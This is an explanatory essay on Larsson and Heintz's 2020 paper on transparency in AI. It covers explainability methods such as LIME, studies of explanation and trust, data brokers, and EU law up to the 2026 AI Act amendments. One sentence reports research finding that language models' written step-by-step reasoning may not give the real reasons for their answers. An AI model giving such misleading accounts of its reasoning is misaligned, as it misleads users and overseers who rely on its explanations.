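# Stefan Larsson and Fredrik Heintz on transparency in artificial intelligence

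## What is the article, and why does it speak of transparency "in AI"?

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI), or AI transparency, is the extent to which people can know and examine an AI system as a whole: its model and data, how organisations use it, and the users and institutions around it. Calls for it multiplied in the 2010s, as employers, public authorities and online platforms handed decisions to software that outsiders could not inspect. By 2019 it was the most common principle in ethics guidelines for AI. Lawyers and social scientists who wrote about it mostly wanted accountability, while computer scientists mostly wanted models whose predictions a person could follow. In *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (2020), Larsson and Heintz tried to give both groups one shared concept.

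Larsson and Heintz came from opposite sides of that divide. Stefan Larsson of Lund University is a lawyer with doctorates in sociology of law and in spatial planning, who studies trust and transparency in data-driven markets. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University is a computer scientist who works on autonomous systems, machine learning and stream reasoning (drawing conclusions from data as they arrive). Heintz also sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the 2019 EU ethics guidelines that he and Larsson discuss.

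The journal Internet Policy Review received Larsson and Heintz's manuscript on 30 April 2019 and published it on 5 May 2020. They call it a conceptual paper. Most of its 16 pages draw distinctions and argue for them, so readers have to judge it by whether those distinctions hold. The only data are two charts of how often the word "transparency" occurs in research publications. Larsson and Heintz run no experiments, survey no users and test no systems. They wrote before the arrival of the chatbots that now dominate discussion of AI, and were concerned with trending topics on Twitter, welfare payments, political advertising and the trade in consumer data.

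A few terms recur throughout. An algorithm, in the strict sense, is a finite step-by-step procedure for solving a class of problems. In machine learning, nobody writes out the rules for the task. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts a model to fit a set of examples, and the model then makes the predictions. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot see or cannot understand. Opacity, the opposite of transparency, may come from secrecy, the observer's lack of skill or the model's complexity. Explainability, often shortened to XAI, is research on making a model's workings or outputs understandable. Larsson and Heintz call it "model-close" and treat it as one part of transparency.

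### Why "in AI" and not "algorithmic"

When Larsson and Heintz wrote, critical researchers mostly spoke of "algorithmic transparency". Taken literally, the phrase covers only a step-by-step procedure, but people who use it usually want to see more. Larsson and Heintz cite as an example *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), a European Parliamentary Research Service study by Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham and colleagues. It lists seven things someone might want to see: the data (their sources, how they were cleaned, whether they are representative); the algorithms; the goals and their ranking, such as how a self-driving car's maker weighs fewer deaths against shorter journeys; the outcomes, such as the number of accidents; compliance with disclosure rules; influence, meaning whether someone has skewed the results to favour a paying party;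 and usage, meaning which personal data the system uses. Only one of the seven concerns algorithms, and Larsson and Heintz ask whether "algorithmic" then refers to a technical component or to a quality of the whole system.

Their other reason is that programmers seldom write discrimination into code. It tends to emerge when a training procedure is applied to a particular body of data. Suppose a firm that has mostly appointed men trains a hiring model on its past appointments. The model may learn to mark women down although no line of the program mentions sex, and an inspector who read the code would find an ordinary training routine. To find the fault, the inspector would need the data, the trained model and a record of its decisions. The European Parliamentary Research Service team came to much the same view, warning that releasing source code would often give no meaningful transparency,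 and that even experts may fail to explain a result when they can see every step.

So Larsson and Heintz prefer a term that covers the whole system. They also want it to connect researchers on algorithmic accountability with the computer scientists who build explainable models, two groups that describe a common problem in different terms.

Larsson and Heintz are right that the old phrase is loose, but it is less clear that a new one is needed, because the Parliament study they use to illustrate the confusion does not suffer from it. Near the start, Koene's team define an "algorithmic system" as the combination of algorithms, data and interface that determines what happens to end users, and they introduce the seven items as areas of "machine learning systems". They were already thinking about whole systems, and adding the word "system" fixes most of what Larsson and Heintz want "AI" to fix.

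The new phrase is also loose, as Larsson and Heintz acknowledge. Computer scientists, lawyers and the public have no agreed definition of AI, and researchers have defined intelligence alone in at least 70 ways. Because of the "AI effect", people also stop counting a solution as AI once a computer can solve a problem that seemed to need intelligence. Yet Larsson and Heintz call transparency in AI a "wider" concept than algorithmic transparency and, in their conclusion, a "less ambiguously broad" one. It sounds odd to say that a wider term based on a contested word is also clearer.

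The two claims are consistent if we distinguish breadth from ambiguity. "Algorithmic transparency" has a narrow literal sense and a wide customary one, and readers often cannot tell which a writer intends. Larsson and Heintz always use "transparency in AI" in the wide sense. This makes clear how much of a system the term covers, but leaves uncertain which systems it covers. A fixed formula that a welfare office uses to calculate benefits is plainly algorithmic, but people disagree about whether it is AI, and those whose benefits it cuts need transparency either way. The AI effect makes this uncertainty worse, since a system could drop out of scope merely by becoming familiar. The term is also clear only because Larsson and Heintz define it. A computer scientist who reads "transparency in AI" without their definition may well take it to mean explainable models.

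Switching terms can also serve a speaker's interests. Larsson (2018), in *Sju nyanser av transparens* ("Seven shades of transparency"), an earlier book chapter on digital platforms, opens with an exchange from Mark Zuckerberg's US Senate hearing in April 2018. Senator Gary Peters told Zuckerberg that a company has to be very transparent about how it constructs its algorithms. Zuckerberg replied that the core question was "A.I. transparency", which people were only starting to study seriously and which would matter over the next decade and beyond. He thus responded to a point about corporate conduct by describing a research problem. Larsson and Heintz intend the opposite effect, since their broad notion of transparency includes ownership and markets, but the phrase alone does not guarantee it.

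### Transparent to whom?

When the object is a whole system that includes people, transparency depends on who is looking. Larsson and Heintz call "transparent to whom?" a key question, which they take from Kemper and Kolkman's *Transparent to whom?* (2019). Kemper and Kolkman argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a "critical audience" of people with the skill, time and will to examine what an organisation discloses. They borrow the idea from the study of glitches in digital art. A glitch makes viewers think about the machine only if they see it as meaningful, and most viewers put it down to a faulty device.

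Their best example is the 2050 Calculator, an energy and emissions model from the British government. Its developers made it open-source so that anyone could explore it, but few people looked at the documentation. The developers also felt that openness made people less inclined to contest the results, because people assume that someone has already checked a model that is open to everyone. Experts can also have trouble scrutinising a model. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British government simulation model, and used a model of the same type itself. This made it well placed to review Pensim2 but unlikely to question that type of model. One of Pensim2's own developers told Kolkman they had "no idea" how colleagues had arrived at some of its parameters.

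These cases come from two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models in government and the analytics industry. The point about the 2050 Calculator rests on its developers' impressions, and no one measured how much less the public challenged it. Still, the cases are enough to show that disclosure doesn't always lead to scrutiny. They also suggest that a model's openness may reduce the scrutiny it gets, which is worse than people simply ignoring what was disclosed.

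Larsson and Heintz draw the partly institutional lesson that someone has to examine algorithms on consumers' behalf, since consumers will not do it themselves. They cite the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's call for "qualitative transparency", which Larsson had interpreted as a call for supervisory authorities to develop their own methods for examining algorithms. The European Parliamentary Research Service team had also asked "By and for whom?" and distinguished four audiences: everyone, regulatory staff, outside forensic analysts, and researchers, possibly only those at accredited institutions. Disclosing information to one group can be right when disclosing it to another would be useless or harmful. Kemper and Kolkman are less hopeful about any audience, because developers update models faster than reviewers can assess them and some behaviour emerges only in use. Even a competent and willing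 inspector would therefore see only part of what a system may do.

### A word that already sounds good

The term "transparency" was in use before it was applied to AI. Larsson and Heintz traced its use by searching the Web of Science, a database of mainly journal articles, for the years 1931 to 2018. The number of publications per year stays close to zero until 1970, rises slightly a few times up to 1989 and then climbs steeply to almost 7,000. They conclude that the concept is relatively new and tie its rise to financial crises in the mid-1990s, corporate scandals in the early 2000s and campaigns against corruption.

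Their second chart, which divides the publications by research area, weakens much of this evidence. Physics comes first with almost 17,000, followed by materials science and optics, while government and law rank eleventh. In the leading fields, "transparency" normally means that light passes through a material, so a large part of the total has nothing to do with openness or accountability. Larsson and Heintz point out the two senses but do not separate them in the yearly count, so the steep rise is poor evidence that a political idea has spread. The yearly count also uses raw numbers, and without the total number of publications in the database for each year, we cannot tell how much of the rise reflects growth in publishing.

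The ideal of transparency is older than the word's recent popularity. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, trace it to the eighteenth century, to a Swedish law of 1766 that gave publishers access to government records and to Jeremy Bentham's belief that people behave better the more strictly others watch them.

The literal sense also matters to Larsson and Heintz because the political sense is based on it. People habitually talk about knowing as if it were seeing, as when they see the point, shed light on a problem or find an argument clear. Larsson and Heintz draw on the linguist Michael Reddy, who in 1979 described how speakers map physical objects onto mental operations, and on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who held that such metaphors organise thought as well as speech. Transparency is another of these metaphors for knowledge, and since people think of knowledge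 as good, transparency sounds good before anyone has said what it is for. The black box sounds menacing for the same reason, since people think of ignorance as being in the dark.

Larsson and Heintz infer that the vocabulary can bias debates about regulation. If the problem is described as a black box, opening it seems the obvious remedy, and anyone who objects seems to favour secrecy. They cite the legal scholar Ida Koivisto, for whom transparency has become a socio-legal ideal whose negative side has received little theoretical attention. The European Parliamentary Research Service team had a similar doubt. They found the image of the black box evocative but asked whether people need to see the inner workings, since calls for transparency usually aim at something else.

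The argument is plausible, but Larsson and Heintz offer no case in which the metaphor changed a law or a vote. The nearest experimental evidence came later and concerns the name of the system. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or "computer program", and asked them to rate what it stood for. In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a system assigns a factory worker to a repair or grades a customer-service employee's calls. Only the term for the system varied, with a human manager as a further comparison. The term affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

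All the participants were native English speakers, most of them British, and they gave quick online ratings, which are very different from a parliamentary committee's deliberations. The experiments still support the general claim that vocabulary shifts judgement. They are also relevant to Larsson and Heintz's choice of terms, because replacing "algorithmic" with "AI" may change how lay readers regard the systems under discussion. Langer and colleagues warn that people can pick such terms strategically.

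### Seeing more without governing more

Larsson and Heintz draw on two critiques of transparency, both of which go further than they do. Ananny and Crawford dispute the usual reasoning that observing a system produces the insight needed to govern it. They describe ten ways this reasoning can fail. For example, an organisation can hide a damaging record among many harmless ones, and exposure may not change how a powerful company behaves. Observing a system at one moment reveals little if the system keeps changing. Even full access may not bring understanding. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers who could see everything in the system could not say precisely where the fault lay. Ananny and Crawford therefore want investigators to look across systems instead of inside them, at how code, data, people and institutions interact.

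Larsson and Heintz read this as support for a wider concept of transparency, which it partly is. Including users, markets and institutions in the concept means looking across a system, much as Ananny and Crawford recommend. But Ananny and Crawford conclude that transparency is an inadequate way to govern algorithmic systems, and widening the concept does not by itself solve the problem they describe, that someone can see every part of a system and still have no power to change it.

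The other critique is Matthew Crain's 2018 study of American data brokers, companies that buy and sell information about people they have no dealings with. Crain finds that transparency faces "insurmountable structural limitations" in this industry. He argues that talk of empowering consumers means little when commercial surveillance is everywhere, and that disclosure may produce only "an illusion of reform".

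The data broker Acxiom is a concrete case, described in Culture Digitally's *Reveal a little to hide a lot* (2013). Acxiom then claimed to hold some 3,000 data points on each of 700 million people. In September 2013, with regulators and the White House asking Congress for privacy legislation, it opened a website where Americans could look up their own marketing profiles, correct them and opt out. The site showed mainly basic facts such as age, income and home ownership. It showed much less of the categories that Acxiom's algorithms had derived from those facts, although those categories contain the judgements about a person. Opting out took many clicks and several forms, while people who corrected their entries improved Acxiom's product. *Reveal a little to hide a lot* calls the site a defensive move to ward off regulation. That motive is inferred from the timing, but the site showed less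 than Acxiom held, whatever the motive. The essay finds a precedent in the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission found that 85% of major websites collected personal information and only 14% said so. The industry responded with a campaign for privacy policies, most of them incomprehensible, and the Commission gave it more time to regulate itself.

American lawmakers still use disclosure. Greisz (2025) describes laws in a handful of states that require data brokers to identify themselves in public registries, because consumers cannot exercise rights against companies they have never heard of. A registry tells consumers who the brokers are, but it does not stop the trade. Larsson and Heintz count the market in consumer data among their six aspects of transparency, because it obscures where data come from and where they go. Crain instead sees the buying and selling of personal information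 as the root of the imbalance of power, and thinks it would remain so even if everyone could see it.

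## What does transparency in AI cover beyond explaining a model?

Larsson and Heintz identify six aspects of transparency besides explainability. They write that research on explainability grew out of a practical worry that many AI applications go unused, partly because people do not trust them. Researchers therefore expect that people who can understand a system will trust it. Larsson and Heintz take this hypothesis from the computer scientist Tim Miller and do not test it.

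### Explaining a single prediction

Larsson and Heintz cite a well-known method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain a single prediction by any model without looking inside the model. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME makes thousands of copies of the patient's record, each with some symptoms removed, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few symptoms, to the model's outputs, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original record. The doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

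In symbols, if *x* is the patient's record, LIME chooses as its explanation *ξ(x)* the formula *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

*G* is the set of simple formulas allowed, and *f* is the model under study. Each *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is the same copy written as a list of the symptoms it keeps. The weight *π* is larger for copies that more closely resemble *x*. The squared term measures how far the formula's answer is from the model's, and *Ω* penalises long formulas. LIME gives up some accuracy to keep the formula short, and the formula holds only for cases close to this patient.

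The explanation method LIME can expose faults that don't show up in a test score. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The model's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

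LIME also has limitations. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", LIME cannot explain this by listing which patches of the picture matter, because the colour covers all of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting procedure introduces its own uncertainty, so users also need to know how far to trust the explanation.

### What people expect from an explanation

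A list of weighted symptoms is not quite what people usually mean by an explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social. Contrastive means that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", it can cite the eight legs, since beetles have six. That answer doesn't help someone who wonders why the animal isn't an octopus. The program should tell that person that it only sorts arthropods, which is a fact about its purpose rather than the picture.

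People also select one or two causes out of very many, and their cognitive biases affect the choice. Explanations are social because they are part of a conversation, in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes. Miller adds that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless they include a cause.

LIME only partly meets these expectations. It is selective, but it picks the features that most influence the model, regardless of what the listener wants to know. It explains each possible label separately, so a doctor who wonders why the model chose flu over a cold has to compare two lists. It cannot answer follow-up questions. Its weights also describe how the model behaves, which may have little to do with what causes the illness.

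### Does explanation produce trust?

In another of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, a good explanation reduced trust. They deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and 10 of the 27 trusted it. After seeing which parts of each picture the model had used, only 3 still did, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. This is the right result for a bad model, and it shows that the hypothesis focuses on the wrong outcome, since what matters is whether people trust good systems and distrust bad ones.

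Specialists do not always manage this. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company examining a model that predicted people's incomes. Each used one of two popular tools that chart how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart. Only four participants questioned the spike. One participant wrote that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

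Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them nonsensical charts that showed the least important features as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it no less ready for use. About two thirds of all participants gave it a high rating for readiness. Several trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

That study covered two tools in one year. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results for 2017 to 2024. The correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with explainability. Atf and Lewis call the link "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their analysis, and it is weak by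 their own scale. Results also differed considerably between studies, with about 78% of that variation due to something other than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular system, and a correlation cannot show that the explanations caused the trust.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested experimentally whether explanations affect trust in software that searches for the best settings. It measured trust with a questionnaire, first without explanations and then with them. When the explanations took the form of rules, the average score rose from 56.4 to 59.9. The rise was statistically significant but less than half the standard deviation, which was 8 points without explanations. The other formats also raised trust. The questionnaire could not show whether the software deserved the extra trust.

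Explanations tend to raise trust a little, but other things matter too. In *Transparency you can trust*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on how people use computers and robots and found no clear pattern of benefits from transparency, because so much depended on context. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped develop a tool to calculate their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because researchers, not a company, had made it. This is a single case, but it supports Larsson and Heintz's view that model explanations cover too little.

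Chatbots can hold the kind of conversation that Miller describes, but their explanations may not give the real reasons for their answers. Atf and Lewis cite Miles Turpin's work on this problem in language models that write out their reasoning step by step. A fluent explanation can therefore lead people to trust a system more than they should.

### Six further aspects, and one insurance quote

Larsson and Heintz draw several aspects of transparency beyond explainability from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way humans reason. Explainability research mainly addresses the mismatch.

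An invented example shows what remains once a model has been explained. Anna looks for car insurance on a comparison site, and an insurer quotes her €940 a year. Her colleague of the same age, with the same car, pays €790. Suppose the insurer can explain its pricing model perfectly for every customer. Of the €150 difference, €60 comes from Anna's postcode and €90 from a "household stability score".

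Larsson and Heintz begin with ownership. Code and data are commercial assets that companies can protect as trade secrets. The insurer may have a perfect explanation and still keep it from Anna. The better the explanation, the more reason the insurer has to withhold it, because a rival who collected enough explained quotes could reconstruct the price list. This is the deliberate secrecy Burrell describes, and only a legal duty or commercial pressure will end it.

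The next aspect is the need to prevent abuse, since openness can defeat a system's purpose. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) compares rankings with predictions. If a review site publishes its criteria, hotels respond by cleaning their rooms more thoroughly, which is what guests want. They may also buy fake reviews, but the site has to guard against those anyway. A predictive model, however, relies on indicators. A person's history of credit card use helps predict whether they will repay a loan, but someone who knows which habits count can imitate them without becoming any more likely to repay.

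Revealing how an insurance model sets prices can encourage both gaming and safer behavior. Drivers who learn that having a garage lowers their price may falsely claim to park in one, while drivers who learn that a driving course lowers it may take the course and become safer. The risk of gaming therefore justifies keeping some inputs secret, but not the whole model.

User literacy, the third aspect, corresponds to Burrell's technical illiteracy. Larsson and Heintz hold that ordinary users' understanding directly affects how transparent a system is in practice, and they point to the teaching of computational thinking in schools. If Anna does not know that insurers set prices individually, she has no reason to ask for an explanation. If she gets one, she may mistake the stability score for a judgement of her driving.

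Education would help, but Kaur and colleagues' results suggest it has limits. Their participants had machine learning experience and a tutorial, yet few could accurately describe what the charts showed, although the more experienced were less easily taken in by nonsense. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), including Heintz, later raised a political objection in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*. They warn that a policy built on literacy may leave individual users to do the scrutiny that companies and authorities need. Under such a policy, Anna would have to study insurance pricing before she could object to her quote.

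Larsson and Heintz then turn to symbols and metaphors, relying on Miller's account of everyday explanation. Someone has to translate a mathematical result into words, charts or icons, and the choice of words can mislead even when the numbers are right. "Household stability" suggests an orderly life, though the score might only count changes of address. Even a perfect explanation of the model would repeat that name along with its effect on the price. The comparison site may also put a green tick and the words "best match" beside the quote, and their meaning does not depend on the insurer's model.

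People can also misread diagrams of a model. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, discuss decision trees, which are simple branching diagrams and among the most transparent models. They cite a study in which people tended to pick the feature at the top of the tree as the most important, although it isn't always. This is another example of the mismatch Burrell describes, and it occurs even though nothing about the model is hidden.

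The fifth aspect, the market in consumer data, involves companies other than the insurer. De Laat mentions pharmacies that sold prescription records to insurance companies, which wanted to use them to predict health risks. Data collected for one purpose can easily mislead when a company uses them for another. In Anna's case, the insurer bought the stability score from a data broker, who had calculated it from records bought elsewhere. The explanation shows that the score added €90 but not how the broker calculated it. If the broker has confused Anna with a previous tenant, the score will be wrong even though the explanation correctly states how much it added.

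Personalised outcomes, the last aspect, make discrimination hard to detect. Each customer sees one price, so nobody outside the company sees the pattern. Suppose people from an ethnic minority pay 12% more on average because many of them live in expensive postcodes. The model contains no information about ethnicity, and every explanation correctly mentions the postcode. De Laat calls this the proxy problem and notes that if a company removes every correlated variable, it also loses information it needs for prediction. To find the pattern, a supervisory authority would need thousands of quotes and data on the customers' ethnicity, which the insurer may not have. It could instead submit test applications and compare the results, but de Laat warns that such audits take a lot of work and reveal only a limited amount.

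Anna could learn from a perfect explanation how the model turned her data into a price, provided that the insurer released it and she could follow it. But she could not learn from it whether the data were right, nor could a regulator learn whether the prices were fair across the population. Burrell's categories fit these last two problems less well than the others, so Larsson and Heintz's list adds something here. Brokers do keep secrets, but even if nobody hid anything and everybody had the necessary skills, the relevant facts would still be scattered among brokers, insurers and customers.

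Larsson and Heintz introduce the list with "such as" and do not argue that it is complete. Its entries also differ in kind, since better literacy makes a system more transparent, while the risk of abuse is a reason to make it less transparent.

### A balance without a rule

Some of these aspects conflict, so Larsson and Heintz conclude that transparency in AI is best seen as "a balancing of interests". They quote an early draft of the EU ethics guidelines, which warned that transparency can enable misuse and that correcting bias may conflict with privacy. Anna's case contains both conflicts. She wants reasons, but the insurer wants to protect its model from rivals and cheats. The regulator needs sensitive data about other customers, who may not want to share it.

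The conclusion is reasonable, but Larsson and Heintz don't rank the interests to be balanced, or say who should decide between them or what should happen when the arguments are even. They call the competing interests "legitimate", but people often disagree about whether an interest is legitimate, for instance when a company calls an ordinary pricing formula a trade secret.

De Laat gives a more definite answer. He starts from the position that everything should be public, then asks which objections justify an exception. After weighing privacy, competition, the risk of people gaming the system and the difficulty of understanding complex models, he concludes that for now only oversight bodies should have full access. He also prefers models that people can understand, even if they are less accurate. Under this rule the regulator would see the insurer's model, data and quotes, but Anna would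 have to rely on the regulator. This is a drawback, particularly if the regulator lacks the staff or skill to use its access.

Perhaps no single rule suits both car insurance and tax fraud detection, and a conceptual paper like Larsson and Heintz's need not supply one. But they could have said who has to justify a departure from openness, as de Laat does. Without that, an insurer that discloses nothing and a campaigner who wants the whole model published can both claim to have struck the right balance.

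## How does the article relate to the EU's trustworthy AI agenda and the law that followed?

Larsson and Heintz wrote during a policy process that began with the EU's AI strategy of April 2018. The European Commission then appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), of which Heintz was a member, to advise it on investment and ethics. In December 2018 the Commission and the member states agreed on a coordinated plan to increase investment, data availability, talent and trust. The AI HLEG published its ethics guidelines in April 2019. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it, including transparency.

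The guidelines divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means that developers document their data and processes so that others can reconstruct how a system reached a result. Explainability covers the technical process and the human decisions around it. Communication means that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. As Larsson and Heintz point out, the AI HLEG already meant more by transparency than explaining a model. They also list obstacles to transparency that none of the three parts directly addresses, such as trade secrets and the market in personal data.

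Many organisations were publishing similar principles. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena examined 84 sets of guidelines, 88% of them published after 2016. They found that transparency was the most common principle, but that the guidelines differed considerably in what they meant by their principles. The organisations therefore agreed on the word "transparency", but not necessarily on what to disclose.

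In the second half of 2019, more than 350 organisations tested the AI HLEG's checklist for companies. The Commission concluded from their feedback that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. Its White Paper of February 2020 proposed to fill such gaps with legislation and build an "ecosystem of trust".

### Three points about the law

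Larsson and Heintz make three points about the law. The first, which comes from the AI HLEG, is that the EU already regulated much of what AI systems do through its rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer protection, product safety and liability. A hiring model that disadvantages women can break equality law even if no statute mentions AI. But someone has to discover the disadvantage before they can use the law.

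Their second point is about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where an organisation may make such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 does not mention an explanation, though recital 71 does. Recitals are part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties by itself. Article 15 separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

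Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that these provisions entitle people only to general information about how a system works, not to an explanation of a particular decision. The same year, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale found the law "restrictive, unclear, or even paradoxical" about when any right to an explanation applies. They also doubted that a clear right would help much, because the explanations computer scientists had developed might not supply the information the law requires. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive rights that they lack the time or expertise to use.

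Third, Larsson and Heintz argue that some areas need new law. They mention algorithm audits and duties that grow with the risk a system poses, an approach that the Commission and Germany's Data Ethics Commission favour. They also cite Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal for a "right to reasonable inferences", which concerns what organisations conclude about people from their data. Larsson and Heintz do not choose between these ideas or explain how any of them would work.

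### A credit score and a €10 phone contract

The EU's highest court settled much of the GDPR dispute in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. It replied that a trade secret excused it from revealing more.

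An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the company had disclosed nothing further. CK went to court again, and in 2022 the judges in Vienna asked the EU court how to interpret the GDPR.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The Court used the non-binding recital 71 to interpret the article, and reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. This goes beyond the general information that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought the law guaranteed.

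The judges also said that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, however complex the system is. Handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The Vienna court might find it sufficient for Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

That is close to the contrastive explanation Miller describes, and to the "counterfactual explanations" that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in a 2017 paper that Larsson and Heintz cite. Suppose a company tells a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She can then check the record or argue that the criterion is unfair, while the company reveals little of its formula. But a few comparisons chosen by the company may leave out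 the most objectionable factor, and she cannot tell from them whether the company refuses people like her unusually often.

The Court also considered trade secrets. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would compromise such a secret. The Court ruled that a member state may not decide the outcome in advance like this. A company that relies on a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

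Larsson and Heintz had called transparency a balancing of interests without saying who should do the balancing. The Court assigned the task to a public body, so the company no longer makes the final decision about what it keeps secret. The Court gave few criteria. Restrictions on access must be proportionate and should not result in a refusal to provide any information at all. Authorities otherwise have to decide case by case, and two of them could reasonably reach different results about similar scores.

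The right still covers only significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court had widened that category in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score. A lending decision may still fall outside the rule if a bank employee seriously weighs the score against other evidence. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

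### What the AI Act added

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, takes the risk-based approach that Larsson and Heintz mentioned. Its strictest transparency duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These systems include parts of regulated products and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing and credit scoring. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop systems, from deployers, the organisations that use them.

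Before most of the high-risk rules could take effect, lawmakers amended them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They cited late technical standards, many countries' delays in setting up authorities, and compliance that was proving more burdensome than expected. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Provision | Whom it mainly serves | Status in early December 2026 | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
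|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Staff who operate AI systems | In effect since February 2025 | A weaker duty |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Organisations using high-risk systems | Not yet in effect | Start moved to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for products |
| Disclosure to people (Article 50) | People who meet AI systems or AI-made content | In effect since August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 for older systems to add machine-readable marks |
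| Confidentiality (Article 78) | Companies and others with sensitive information | In effect since August 2025 | None |
| Explanation of decisions (Article 86) | People affected by high-risk systems | Formally in effect since August 2026 | Same wording, but a delay to the high-risk rules it relies on |

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Future of Privacy Forum regards the new version as less strict. Both versions concern the people who run a system, whereas Larsson and Heintz were thinking of ordinary users. Staff who understand a credit score may explain it better to a customer, but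 Article 4 does not require anyone to teach the customer.

Article 13 also addresses professionals. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This is sensible, since a bank that doesn't understand its scoring system cannot explain it to anyone. But Article 86, on explanations, formally took effect first. Once it covers a system, a deployer may have to explain decisions made with software that the provider did not yet have to make interpretable.

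Article 50 turns part of what the AI HLEG called communication into law. According to the European Commission, providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes and about systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. Formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. These duties matter more now that chatbots are in everyday use, but they mainly require disclosure that AI is present. CK, for example, already knew that software had assessed her but needed to know why it had turned her down.

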